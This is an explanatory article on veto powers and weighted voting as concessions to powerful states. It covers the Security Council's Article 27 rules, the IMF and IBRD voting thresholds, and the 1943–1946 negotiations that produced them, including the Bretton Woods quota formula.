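# Veto powers and weighted voting as concessions to powerful states in founding international institutions

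## How vetoes and weighted votes work

International institutions usually start from the formal equality of states. The Charter of the United Nations (UN) lists "sovereign equality" first among the organisation's principles, and every member has one vote in the General Assembly. But some of the most powerful bodies that governments designed at the end of the Second World War give a few states much more say than the rest. On the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorise force, any one of five states can veto a decision by voting against it, however many others are in favour. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, and the World Bank, which finances development, use weighted voting, in which members hold different numbers of votes, roughly in line with their economic size or the money they have paid in.

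Founders offer such privileges because the states an institution needs most are also the ones that lose least by staying out. The strongest states supply most of the armies and the money, and they can often get what they want by acting alone or with a few allies. The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, faltered without the United States, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

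A state's outside option is what it can get by staying out of an institution or acting without it. A state joins, and stays, only if membership is worth at least as much to it as that option, a condition economists call the participation constraint. Suppose a strong state values membership on equal terms at 6 and its outside option at 8. It will stay out unless it receives a privilege worth at least 2. A privilege worth 5 would also bring it in, but would give away 3 more than the founders needed to. If the state valued equal membership at 9, it would join without any privilege.

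Much of the debate over the veto and the weighted vote concerns which of these cases fits the 1940s. Security Council Report calls the veto the "sine qua non" of the UN's creation. Brookings' 2019 commentary *The governance of the International Monetary Fund at age 75* similarly argues that powerful countries, particularly the United States, would not let the system function without the large majorities that the IMF requires for its most important decisions. Both claims assume that the participation constraint was tight, but neither source tests whether a smaller concession would have met it.

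### The Security Council

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. Article 23 of the Charter names five of them as permanent: China, France, the Soviet Union (whose seat Russia now holds), the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and a retiring member cannot be re-elected immediately. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so its decisions can bind states that did not vote on them.

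Article 27 of the UN Charter gives each of the Security Council's fifteen members one vote. Decisions on procedural matters need nine votes in favour from any members, and a permanent member cannot veto them, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024) confirms. Decisions on all other matters also need nine votes, but these must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members".

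The United Nations' *Voting System* explains that only a negative vote counts as a veto, although that phrase, taken literally, would also let a permanent member block a draft by abstaining. A permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it may therefore abstain, and the draft passes if nine others support it. An early volume of the United Nations repertory, the official record of how UN bodies have applied the Charter, already lists cases in which permanent members abstained by choice.

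The nine-vote threshold matters too, though it draws less attention. The five permanent members cannot pass anything by themselves, since they need four elected members to join them. Any seven elected members can defeat a draft by withholding support, because only eight possible votes then remain. In principle all five permanent members could abstain while nine of the ten elected members carried a resolution. (Until 1965 the Council had eleven members and the threshold was seven, as the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* records.)

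Article 27 also places one restriction on the permanent members, known as obligatory abstention. A party to a dispute may not vote on decisions about peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter or about settlement through regional bodies under Article 52(3). The rule does not apply to Chapter VII, which empowers the Council to impose sanctions and use force. A permanent member fighting a war must therefore abstain when the Council votes to recommend terms of settlement, but it can veto enforcement measures against itself.

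The rule for amending the United Nations Charter protects the veto. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly's members and then ratification by two-thirds of all UN members, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". This is stricter than the veto in one respect. A permanent member can let a resolution through by abstaining, but an amendment takes effect only if every permanent member ratifies it under its own constitutional procedures. A permanent member can therefore block an amendment by not ratifying it, without voting against it.

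### The IMF and the World Bank

Every IMF member has a quota, an assigned share that determines how much it pays in and most of its votes, and affects how much it may borrow. The Fund expresses quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own reserve asset, whose value follows a basket of five currencies. The formula that guides quotas gives a weight of 50% to gross domestic product, 30% to openness (a country's current payments and receipts), 15% to the variability of its receipts and capital flows, and 5% to its reserves, then narrows the differences between members' results. Governments set the quotas and do not have to follow the formula. In 2019, Brookings noted, China's quota of 6.4% was about half of what the formula produced.

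The voting rule itself is in Article XII of the Fund's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, which the Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985) reproduces. A member's votes are the sum of two parts:

votes = basic votes + (quota in SDRs ÷ 100,000)

Every IMF member gets the same number of basic votes simply for being a member, and together these make up only 5.502% of all votes. In April 2017, the United States had 831,407 votes, or 16.53% of the total, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017). That implies about 5.03 million votes in all and, with 189 members at the time, some 1,460 basic votes each. Basic votes therefore made up less than 0.2% of the United States' votes but about 70% of Montenegro's 2,069.

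The value of a share of votes depends on the majority that a decision needs. Most decisions, including those on individual loans, need only a majority of the votes cast. Others, such as setting the rates that the IMF charges borrowers and suspending a member's voting rights, need 70% of the total voting power. *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*, the IMF's summary of the treaty, lists changes in quotas and allocations of SDRs among the decisions that need the highest majority, 85%. Amendments to the treaty also need 85%, along with acceptance by three-fifths of the members.

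The United States holds 16.49% of the votes in the IMF, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). If a change needs 85% of the votes and every other member supports it, the total reaches only 83.51% and the change fails. Any share above 15% is enough to block such a change, but a share of exactly 15% is not, because the other members then have the 85% they need. The threshold matters as much as the share. The IMF's original Articles, available in full on govinfo, the US government's online archive, required only four-fifths of the votes to change quotas, so a 16.49% share would not have been enough to block a change under that rule.

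The Fund's 85% threshold applies to total voting power, not votes cast, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. A member with more than 15% of the votes can therefore block a decision by abstaining, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can abstain to let one pass.

The 85% requirement applies only to the decisions listed in the Articles, but accounts of the American position sometimes overstate its reach. Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision-making and governance*, a guide from a civil-society group that monitors both institutions, applies the requirement to "substantive issues" in general. The United States cannot block a loan by its own votes. To block a decision that needs 70%, it would need allies to bring the opposition above 30%. Any other group of members with more than 15% of the votes between them can also block decisions that need 85%.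 Japan and China together had 12.25% in 2017 and would have needed one more sizeable partner.

Small states have some protection as well. An amendment needs the approval of three-fifths of the Fund's 191 members, or 115, so 77 members can defeat one even if they hold very few votes between them. No member's quota can change without its consent. Every member can veto amendments to that rule, to the right to withdraw, and to a rule protecting a member's control over the par value of its currency, because these amendments require unanimity. Withdrawal is easy on paper, since it takes effect on the day the Fund receives written notice, so the participation constraint continues to apply long after a state has joined.

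The Fund's executive board, which runs its daily business, usually decides by consensus, so formal votes are rare, as the Bretton Woods Project notes. The weights still matter because directors can work out in advance who would win a vote. The consent requirement can also hold up a change that nearly everyone supports. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented to a general quota increase, too few for it to take effect, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ* (2025). A year later the US Treasury was still seeking approval from Congress, as *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reported, even though the increase would leave voting shares unchanged.

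The World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), resembles a company whose shareholders are states. Members have one vote for each share they hold, plus basic votes. The *IBRD Articles of Agreement* set basic votes at 5.55% of the total, which again favours small members only slightly. The World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* lists Afghanistan with 0.02% of the capital and 0.05% of the votes, and Australia with 1.42% of the capital and 1.37% of the votes.

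Amendments to the IBRD's articles need three-fifths of the members with 85% of the voting power, the same test as at the Fund. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* gives the American share as 15.98% and says no other member has more than 15%. The World Bank's *United States* gives the American share as 16.05% for April 2026. Both figures exceed the 15% blocking threshold by about one percentage point, a thinner margin than at the Fund. The American veto also covers less at the Bank, because an increase in the IBRD's capital needs only three-quarters of the votes, under the text in the *Bretton Woods Agreement Act*, and the United States cannot prevent one alone. In the International Development Association, the arm of the Bank that lends to the poorest countries, the American share is below 10%.

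### Kinds of privilege

Writers often use "veto" for both the Security Council's rule and the American position at the IMF. These vetoes have different foundations, and neither is the same as holding a permanent seat or a majority of the votes.

| Privilege | Where it comes from | What the holder can do alone | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named veto | The treaty names the holder | Stop a decision | The five permanent members on substantive matters |
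| Blocking minority | A share of votes larger than the opposition a decision can survive | Stop decisions that need a special majority | The United States at the IMF, with 16.49% against a threshold of 85% |
| Permanent seat | The treaty names the holder | Take part in every decision, with one vote | The same five on procedural matters |
| Majority holding | More than half of all votes | Pass ordinary decisions and stop any decision | No member of the Council, the IMF or the IBRD |

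A state can pass a decision alone only if it holds a majority of the votes. A veto or a blocking minority can only prevent change, so it is most valuable to a state that is satisfied with the status quo. A state that wants action still has to win other states' votes, although it can offer its consent in exchange for changes to a draft.

A named veto does not depend on its holder's strength. France and the United Kingdom would keep theirs however far their economies fell behind those of India or Brazil. A state with a blocking minority, however, loses it once its share of the votes falls to 15%. Votes above that threshold add nothing to its power to block, so it can give some up and keep its veto. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that the United States did this, letting its share fall over the decades to make room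 for new members and reduce its financial commitment while keeping its veto over major decisions.

Some privileges are based on custom and are not written in any treaty. A European has by custom headed the IMF, and an American the World Bank, since the two institutions were founded.

### Legitimacy and evidence

Unequal rules raise doubts about two kinds of legitimacy. An institution is normatively legitimate if it has a right to rule by some moral standard, and sociologically legitimate if states and publics believe it has that right. It can have either kind without the other. Brookings is mainly concerned with normative legitimacy. It defends weighted voting by arguing that equal votes for India and Vanuatu would defy common sense, and that weights tied to objective measures adjust as the world changes. It finds no such defence for a veto that France has and India lacks. The argument is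 stronger for weighted voting in principle than for the IMF in practice, because the IMF's weights have not kept up with the measures, as China's quota shows. The Congressional Research Service is concerned with sociological legitimacy when it warns that developing countries may turn less often to lenders they see as dominated by the West.

Each kind of evidence on these questions has limits. Membership lists show which states joined, but researchers have to infer what a state would have done without its privilege. Archives are most useful where they preserve what officials told their own governments, since negotiators have an incentive to exaggerate their readiness to walk out. Comparing institutions can show whether strong states accepted weaker privileges elsewhere, but institutions differ in how much they can demand of members. Formal models can show when a privilege would be necessary,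 but only under assumptions about outside options that the models cannot confirm. Voting and reform records show how states used their privileges and which changes failed, but they omit proposals that nobody made because a veto was certain. Public statements show what governments are willing to say about the rules. Surveys and experiments measure what people believe about the rules, which is evidence only of sociological legitimacy.

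## The making of the Security Council veto, 1943–1945

American planning papers show that planners considered alternatives to the veto early on. In the *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt* (1943), Cordell Hull sent Franklin Roosevelt a plan for a security organisation run by a small executive council. The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China would sit on the council indefinitely, and elected members would fill the other seats.

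Hull's planners had not agreed on how the council should take its gravest decisions, such as imposing terms of settlement or using force, so they gave Roosevelt a paper with two options. The first required all four permanent members to agree, and the second required only three. Under the second, the planners sketched possible obligations for an outvoted power, ranging from carrying out the decision to standing aside without obstructing the others. Under either option, the council would not count the vote of any state directly involved in the dispute. Roosevelt initialled the paper "OK FDR" on 3 February 1944 with both options still in it.

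The loosest version was a smaller concession than the veto, because it would have let a great power keep its own forces out of a war without letting it stop everyone else. By the summer of 1944 the American draft instead required unanimity among the permanent members, with a special procedure, still to be devised, for disputes involving one of them. In *A League of Their Own*, Roberts (2019) found from the Soviet archives that Soviet planners had favoured unanimity from the start. In December 1943 Boris Shtein, a diplomat with long experience of the League of Nations, proposed a council of the same four states that could act only when all of them consented.

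### Voting in one's own case

American, British and Soviet delegations met at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, from 21 August to 28 September 1944. A Chinese delegation then replaced the Soviet one for another week, because the Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and Stalin did not want to negotiate with China, which was.

James (2023) argues in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* that the leaders of all four powers wanted a veto for nearly all purposes, although popular histories often describe it as something Stalin forced on reluctant allies. The powers disagreed about obligatory abstention, the rule that a party to a dispute may not vote on it. The British and Americans wanted the rule to bind the permanent members too, on the old legal principle that nobody may judge their own case, but the Soviet delegation refused.

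Abstention would have hurt the Soviet Union more than its allies. On the original Council of eleven, any five members could stop a decision by withholding support. The United States could expect four other members to support it in most disputes, but the Soviet Union, the Council's only communist state, could not. Soviet leaders also remembered that the League had expelled their country in December 1939 for invading Finland. Dolff (2010), in *The Creation of the United Nations Organization*, describes the absolute veto as the Kremlin's "ultimate fail-safe" in case the new organisation turned hostile.

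Roosevelt appealed to Stalin directly on 8 September. Stalin replied in *Marshal Stalin to President Roosevelt* (1944) that the four powers must be unanimous on all questions, even those that directly concerned one of them, and complained of "absurd prejudices" against the Soviet Union. *Bruce to Curtin*, a cable from Australia's high commissioner in London, reported that the British ambassador to Moscow had "considerable sympathy" with the Soviet view that the demand for abstention showed suspicion, obviously of the Soviets. Meanwhile Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, rejected a compromise that the delegations' staffs had drafted. The conference's proposals, published in October, left the Council's voting procedure open.

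That autumn Alger Hiss, a State Department official, circulated draft advice to the president. It recommended the split rule that later went into Article 27, under which parties to a dispute had to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement but permanent members kept a full veto on enforcement. Among other things, this would let the United States prevent any use of its forces without its consent. If neither Moscow nor London would agree, the United States should "reluctantly accept" a veto over everything, provided that the Charter described it as temporary. It might last for a fixed number of years, or until the permanent seats changed. The drafters thought that the public at home and abroad would accept a temporary veto.

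Roosevelt proposed the split rule to Stalin in December. Stalin (1944) replied on the 26th, accepting the parts about procedure and rejecting the rest: "I must insist on our former stand". He argued that excluding a permanent member from a vote at any stage would allow others to play the great powers off against each other, and that in theory a majority of the permanent members could be shut out of a decision.

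James reports that on 8 January 1945 Roosevelt told his advisers he was still worried about what would happen if the United States had a dispute with Mexico and the Council took it up without an American vote. The split rule would have only partly addressed this worry, because the United States could have vetoed any attempt to enforce terms but would have had to abstain while the Council recommended them.

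Three days later Leo Pasvolsky, who led the American drafting, talked with Gromyko. In *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the Secretary of State (Pasvolsky)* (1945), he recorded telling the ambassador that the United States had already conceded a great deal. It now accepted that the great powers must be unanimous on every matter of action, from sanctions to the admission of new members. It asked only that a great power abstain when the Council decided whether to investigate a dispute involving that power, call on the parties to settle it, or recommend terms. Pasvolsky said that neither the American public nor the smaller nations would wholeheartedly support the organisation without at least this much. Gromyko then suggested, as a personal idea, that the Council might discuss any matter freely, even one that involved a great power, but that every decision would still need the great powers'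 unanimous vote.

On the same day, Roosevelt met a group of senators. In *Extracts From the Diary of Edward R. Stettinius, Jr., Secretary of State* (1945), Stettinius, who had succeeded Hull, noted a report that the president had gone further than expected towards the Soviet position. Roosevelt thought he would probably have to yield on unanimity, and that the Soviet government would in return drop its demand for seventeen General Assembly votes, one for the Soviet Union and one for each of its sixteen republics.

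The negotiations at Yalta in February 1945 almost had a different outcome. Stalin resisted abstention on the first day, and Winston Churchill was by then inclined to give in to him, although his own foreign secretary openly objected. The Americans presented the split rule again on 6 February, and Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted it the next day. The Soviet Union also received extra seats in the Assembly for Ukraine and Belorussia.

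| Position | Can a permanent member block the peaceful settlement of its own dispute? | Can it block enforcement against itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Hull's memorandum, December 1943 | No | No |
| Britain and the United States at Dumbarton Oaks | No | No |
| Soviet Union, September to December 1944 | Yes | Yes |
| Roosevelt's proposal of December 1944, agreed at Yalta | No | Yes |

Historians disagree about why Stalin gave way. He may have done so in exchange for the extra seats, or he may have misunderstood a complicated formula and believed that he could still veto discussion. Roberts thinks it more likely that Stalin wanted an organisation that would hold the great powers together for fifty years, and valued his allies' satisfaction more than the protection he gave up. The June quarrel over the veto on discussion fits the misunderstanding explanation fairly well, but Gromyko, at least, had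 shown in January that he understood the difference between voting and discussion.

### San Francisco

Fifty nations met in San Francisco from 25 April to 26 June 1945 to turn these agreements into a Charter. Every part of it needed a two-thirds majority, as the United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference* records, so seventeen of the fifty delegations could have defeated any clause. But the Charter would come into force only when all five prospective permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it, so any one of the five could block a Charter that left out the veto.

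Herbert Evatt, Australia's minister for external affairs, became the best-known critic of the Yalta formula, which around twenty delegations wanted to narrow, according to Dee's *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*. Evatt told the press that small states did not mind a veto "on a shooting-match", because the big powers would have to do the shooting, but that they objected to one "on a talking match". He accepted that one power could block sanctions and force, but wanted any seven of the Council's eleven members to be able to investigate a dispute and try to settle it. The Yalta formula stopped well short of this. The Soviet Union could still prevent the Council from conciliating between two South American states, for example, because it would not be a party to their dispute.

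On 22 May the smaller countries gave the conference's four sponsors (the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China) a list of 23 questions about what the veto would cover. The nineteenth was the most awkward: who would decide whether a decision was procedural, and could a permanent member veto that ruling?

The questions exposed a disagreement among the sponsors. As late as March the State Department had said publicly that no member could veto the discussion of a dispute. Forde and Evatt (1945) reported to Canberra, in *Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, that on the evening of 1 June the Soviet ambassador, Gromyko, told the other great powers that the veto did apply to discussion. Gromyko was passing on a reply from Moscow. James attributes the claim to Molotov, but Molotov had left San Francisco in early May.

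Harry Hopkins, an adviser whom Roosevelt had relied on and Stalin respected, was already in Moscow to negotiate over Poland. Stettinius asked him to raise the matter, pointing out in a telegram that the State Department published as *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union* (1945) that the Soviet side had accepted an American statement on full discussion at Yalta. Hopkins brought it up on 6 June. Stalin asked Molotov what the argument was about, as if he had never heard of it, then called it "an insignificant matter" and accepted the American position. Gromyko signalled his assent in San Francisco the next day. The concession may have been incomplete, since the Press Association's *Veto on Discussion* cites a *New York Times* correspondent who thought the Soviet wording fell short of what the Americans had first asked for.

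The sponsors could now answer the small states together, and on 8 June they issued a joint statement defending the Yalta text as it stood. They replied to the nineteenth question that doubts about what was procedural would seldom arise, because the Charter named the procedural articles. If a doubt did arise, resolving it would be a substantive decision, subject to the veto. A permanent member could thus veto the claim that a matter was procedural and then veto the matter itself. James remarks that a lawyer might have advised the small states not to ask. Charles Webster, who was in the British delegation, later suspected that the many challenges to the veto had led the great powers to assert it more strongly.

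Evatt kept pressing in committee, and at one point proposed that three permanent members should have to vote against a measure to defeat it. Tom Connally, a Texas senator in the American delegation, replied that the delegates could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up his copy of the draft and threw the pieces on the table. On another occasion he said that the United States could simply make an alliance with Britain and Russia "and be done with it".

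In the early hours of 13 June, the committee rejected the Australian amendment, which would have removed the veto from conciliation, by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and 5 delegations absent. Minutes later, in *Evatt to Chifley*, a cable to the acting prime minister, Evatt (1945) called the result "remarkable evidence of general approval". New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba had voted with Australia, and the abstainers included Belgium, Canada and India, which had declared support for Australia's general position. Evatt had a campaign to justify, but he was partly right, because only 20 of the 50 delegations voted to keep the veto on conciliation. The amendment would still have failed even if every abstainer had supported it, because 25 votes to 20 is well short of the required two-thirds.

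The committee approved the voting formula itself by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba against and 15 abstentions. (James dates the vote to 20 June, though accounts differ.) The abstainers could have blocked the formula by voting no, since 30 votes out of 47 is 64%, short of a two-thirds majority. They did not because a defeat would probably have left them with no organisation at all. Dee writes that Evatt had never planned to force a deadlock or drive out a great power, and that he intended to vote for the Charter whether or not his amendments passed. The small states were willing to join even with the veto in the text, and the great powers could see this.

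The US Senate consented to the Charter on 28 July by 89 votes to 2.

### What the small states gained

Evatt obtained none of the amendments to the veto that he wanted. The small states had more success in expanding the powers of the General Assembly. The sponsors had wanted to confine it to general principles, but the small states won it the right to discuss and make recommendations on anything within the scope of the Charter. Evatt secured these broader powers in direct negotiation with Stettinius and Gromyko. At the end, he presented three versions of the text and demanded that they accept one. The main exception is that the Assembly may not make recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks.

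The Latin American states, with Australian support, objected to a rule that would have required regional alliances to get the Council's permission to act, because a single veto could have left them defenceless. They got Article 51, which recognises a right of self-defence, although the British delegation supplied the wording and the Americans wanted to protect their own influence in the hemisphere. Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter* explains that the article let regional defence pacts operate before the UN intervened and became the legal basis for the North Atlantic alliance. Article 51 did more to limit the harm a veto could do than any attempt to rewrite the voting rule.

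Because Stalin backed down, no great power could stop the Council from hearing a state's case. The small states also obtained a stronger Economic and Social Council and a requirement that colonial powers regularly send the UN statistics on the economic, social and educational development of their dependencies. Dee counts 26 of Australia's 38 amendments that the conference adopted, accepted in principle or made unnecessary through other changes.

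### Whether the powers would have joined without a veto

The usual view is that there would have been no United Nations without the veto. Richard Goldstone, a former war crimes prosecutor whom James quotes, writes that there is "no question" that China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States would otherwise have stayed out. Harry Truman, who became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945, wrote in his memoirs that "without such a veto no arrangement would have passed the Senate".

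James argues that the number of vetoes, their holders and their scope could all have turned out differently. He accepts that the strongest states had to have a veto, and calls three the "irreducible number", one each for the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. His disagreement with Goldstone is therefore about how much the founders gave away beyond this minimum.

Truman published his memoirs ten years after the event and had reason to defend the Charter, but the American papers of 1944 support him on the need for control over American forces. Hiss's drafts, written to advise the president rather than to persuade a foreign government, treat that control as essential. The history of the League also supports this. Its unanimity rule gave every member a veto, but the Senate still refused to join, because many senators feared that the Covenant would oblige the country to fight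 regardless of what the League's Council decided. They seem to have cared most about who could commit American troops. A veto on enforcement would address that concern, and so might the right to stand aside in Hull's memorandum.

The Senate's 89 to 2 vote for the Charter is poor evidence of whether ratification depended on the veto. Consent to a treaty requires two-thirds of the senators voting, so 61 of the 91 votes would have been enough, and the Charter would still have passed if 28 of its supporters had voted against it. Nobody knows how many of them would have opposed a Charter without the veto, because the Senate never voted on one.

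The Soviet government's concessions on other issues are better evidence of its priorities than its speeches. It had wanted an organisation devoted to security and accepted one with economic and social functions as well. It gave up a proposed international air force, agreed to a larger role for the Assembly and took two extra seats instead of sixteen, but it never gave up its veto over the use of force. Roberts and Dolff both find that Stalin valued the organisation highly, contrary to an older view that he joined mainly to avoid the stigma of staying away. He valued it as a body in which the great powers would act together or not at all, and it would have been worth much less to him without the veto, so his interest in it does not show that he would have settled for less. He also had another source of security in the belt of occupied states in eastern Europe, which he was building as a buffer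 whatever happened in San Francisco.

The case is weaker for Britain. Dolff writes that Roosevelt won British support without much difficulty, partly because Churchill knew that the empire's power was fading. The British delegation went to Dumbarton Oaks ready to give up Britain's vote in any dispute to which it was a party, including votes on enforcement. This suggests that Britain might have accepted a much narrower veto, which counts somewhat against James's claim that its veto was indispensable.

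### France and China

Neither France nor China had to be won over with concessions. The Chinese government was so eager for recognition as a leading power that its consent, in Dolff's account, "was not difficult to obtain". China owed its place to Roosevelt, who wanted a counterweight in Asia. When Roosevelt proposed in 1942 that four powers should police the peace, Stalin welcomed the idea in a message that named all of them except China.

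Before San Francisco, the French government signalled that France would not become a permanent member, and it considered leading the smaller nations instead. Stettinius courted France, and its leaders reconsidered once they accepted that other states would have vetoes whatever France did. One diplomat cabled Paris that a veto could be a serious annoyance in some cases, but that in others it might stop the Council from "meddling unduly" in French affairs. The government was very concerned about its colonies. Even at San Francisco, the French delegation proposed treating the Council's recommendations as procedural, which would have exempted them from the veto, according to the American delegation's minutes in the State Department's records.

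France hesitated to accept a veto, so it is unlikely to have needed one as a condition of joining the UN. Its reluctance may have come partly from hurt pride, since the Big Three had not invited it to Yalta, but no one appears to have feared that it would boycott the organization. Britain supported a French veto because it wanted a second colonial power on the Council and a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe. Soviet officials were divided over France and agreed largely to please the Americans. The offer also deprived the small states of a potential leader in their campaign against the veto, which gradually collapsed after France accepted.

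The list of veto holders remained unsettled for a long time. Roosevelt pressed for a while to include Brazil as a sixth, and Stalin would have preferred only two, the Soviet Union and the United States. These possible lists differ only in states whose participation was never in doubt. The vetoes of France and China served the existing great powers' plans for the postwar balance of power and were not needed to satisfy the participation constraint.

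### How much the veto had to cover

The founders probably made their largest unnecessary concession in the scope of the veto. American officials most consistently described a need to control their own armed forces, and Evatt was willing to grant that. The final text also lets a permanent member block an investigation, a recommendation to two states in a dispute, the admission of a new member and the decision on whether a question is procedural. None of these decisions would send soldiers to war. Gromyko made the best argument for including them. He told Pasvolsky that the Council's first decision, on whether a situation threatened the peace at all, mattered so much that a split over it would destroy the unity of the great powers. Pasvolsky answered that the split would exist whether or not the rules allowed a vote that would reveal it.

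The great powers' statements do not reliably show what they would have accepted. Stalin wrote in December 1944 that he must insist on a vote in disputes involving the Soviet Union, but six weeks later he dropped the demand for cases of peaceful settlement. His government claimed a veto over discussion on 1 June 1945 and abandoned the claim within a week. Stettinius later wrote that there would have been no United Nations if Stalin had backed Molotov on this, but Stalin called the point insignificant. American statements were also unreliable. A few months after his colleagues had advised the president that the public would tolerate a full veto for a time, Pasvolsky told Gromyko that the American public would not fully support the organisation without some obligatory abstention.

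This kind of exaggeration helps in a negotiation, but private expectations were not much more accurate. Roosevelt guessed that Stalin would hold firm on voting and give way on the extra seats. He was wrong about voting and only partly right about the seats. It is impossible to judge whether Connally's threat to tear up the Charter was serious, because no one tested it. The delegates either believed him or found it prudent to act as if they did.

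Stalin's two retreats show that he first demanded more than the minimum he would accept, but not what that minimum was. He never gave up the right to veto enforcement against the Soviet Union, and after December 1944 no other great power asked him to. At San Francisco, the Netherlands proposed that a party to a dispute should have no vote on whether it had committed aggression, but the Dutch had nothing to bargain with.

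Delegates also argued over how long the veto should last. Evatt thought great-power dominance suited a period of transition, and he wanted to make the Charter easier to amend. Under his proposal, an amendment would pass if two successive Assemblies approved it by a two-thirds majority and three of the five permanent members agreed. The Soviet Union wanted a permanent charter and refused. The American delegation had some sympathy, but it would not let other states alter a treaty that Congress had approved. Less than a year earlier, officials in Washington had been prepared to accept a broader veto than the one in the Charter, as long as it was temporary.

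## The making of IMF and World Bank votes, 1943–1946

The US Treasury worked out the IMF's voting system while the State Department was planning the Security Council, and it ranked the major powers in much the same order. In April 1943 Harry Dexter White, the Treasury's chief international economist, asked his colleague Raymond Mikesell for a formula that would turn a country's gold and dollar holdings, national income and foreign trade into a quota. White left the weights to Mikesell but decided the main results in advance. The United States was to get about $2.9 billion, Britain and its colonies about half as much, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again. He wanted the quotas to total about $10 billion.

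This account comes from Mikesell's 1994 memoir, which Buira quotes at length in *The Governance of the International Monetary Fund*. White mainly wanted the Big Four of the wartime alliance to have the largest quotas, in an order that Roosevelt and his secretary of state had already agreed. Mikesell confessed to "a certain amount of freedom" with his estimates, and later called the formula his "claim to infamy", according to Economist's View's *An Insider's View of the Bretton Woods Negotiations* (2006). A memoir written fifty years after the event is weak evidence for exact words, but Fund staff supported its substance in the IMF's *Alternative Quota Formulas* (2001), where they acknowledged that the weights "reflected preconceived notions" about the size of the Fund and its members.

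### What the formula gave

The IMF staff paper sets out the formula:

quota = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y)

Y is national income in 1940, and R is gold and foreign exchange reserves on 1 July 1943. M and X are average yearly imports and exports in 1934–38, and V is the gap between the best and worst export years of that period. Income and reserves measured what a country could contribute. Imports and swings in exports measured how much it might need to borrow. The last bracket raised the quotas of countries that exported a large part of their income. (The paper prints the weight on imports as 0.010, but a revision in the 1960s that halved the original weights left it at 0.05, so 0.10 must be right.)

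Approximate figures for the United States show how the formula worked:

| Term | Weight | American figure | Contribution to the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 2% | $77.8 billion | $1,556 million |
| Gold and foreign exchange | 5% | $22.4 billion | $1,120 million |
| Average imports | 10% | $2.2 billion | $220 million |
| Gap between best and worst export years | 10% | $1.2 billion | $120 million |

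These contributions add up to about $3.0 billion. American exports averaged about $2.7 billion, or 3.5% of national income, so the last bracket raises the total to about $3.1 billion, slightly more than White had asked for.

Britain and its colonies had a national income of about $26.4 billion, less than the Soviet Union's $32 billion. But British imports averaged about $4.2 billion a year, and because the formula gives weight to trade, Britain's result is roughly $1.2 billion. Soviet income contributes $640 million, but the country's entire foreign trade in 1937 came to only about $800 million, so the trade terms add less than $100 million. The Soviet Union would have needed more than $8 billion of reserves, over a third of the American stock, to reach the $1.2 billion it eventually received. Moscow kept its gold holdings secret, but if they were worth $2 billion, the formula gives about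 $800 million.

Mikesell could not have placed the Soviet Union just behind Britain by changing the weights in the quota formula, since a heavier weight on income would have raised the American quota even more than the Soviet one. That ranking had to come from generous estimates or a political decision.

### Bargaining at Bretton Woods

Delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, from 1 to 22 July 1944. When the committee on quotas asked Mikesell to explain his figures, he gave what he called a "rambling twenty-minute seminar" on the factors involved and did not reveal the formula. He tried to make the process look scientific but thought the delegates could tell it was mostly political.

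The American delegates discussed the politics openly among themselves. The Bretton Woods Committee (2024), a group that supports the two institutions, quotes minutes from the first days of the conference. One speaker said that "Russia is necessary to winning the war", that it wanted about 10% of the quotas, and that it was well worth giving the Soviets much more than they would otherwise be entitled to. On trade alone, India deserved more than China, but the Americans had "to keep China happy" if they were to beat Japan. These minutes are stronger evidence than Mikesell's memoir because they record what delegates said privately at the time.

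The table compares White's targets with the formula's results and the amounts governments accepted. The last two columns come from Knorr's *The Bretton Woods Institutions in Transition* (1948).

| Member | White's target, 1943 | Rough result of the formula | Fund quota | Bank subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $2,900 million | $3,100 million | $2,750 million | $3,175 million |
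| United Kingdom | About half the American quota | $1,200 million | $1,300 million | $1,300 million |
| Soviet Union | Slightly below Britain | $800 million, if it held $2 billion of gold | $1,200 million | $1,200 million |
| China | Somewhat below the Soviet Union | No reliable figures | $550 million | $600 million |

The American and British quotas were fairly close to the formula. The Soviet quota was about 50% larger than the formula would support and made up nearly 14% of the total. China kept fourth place, with less than half the Soviet amount.

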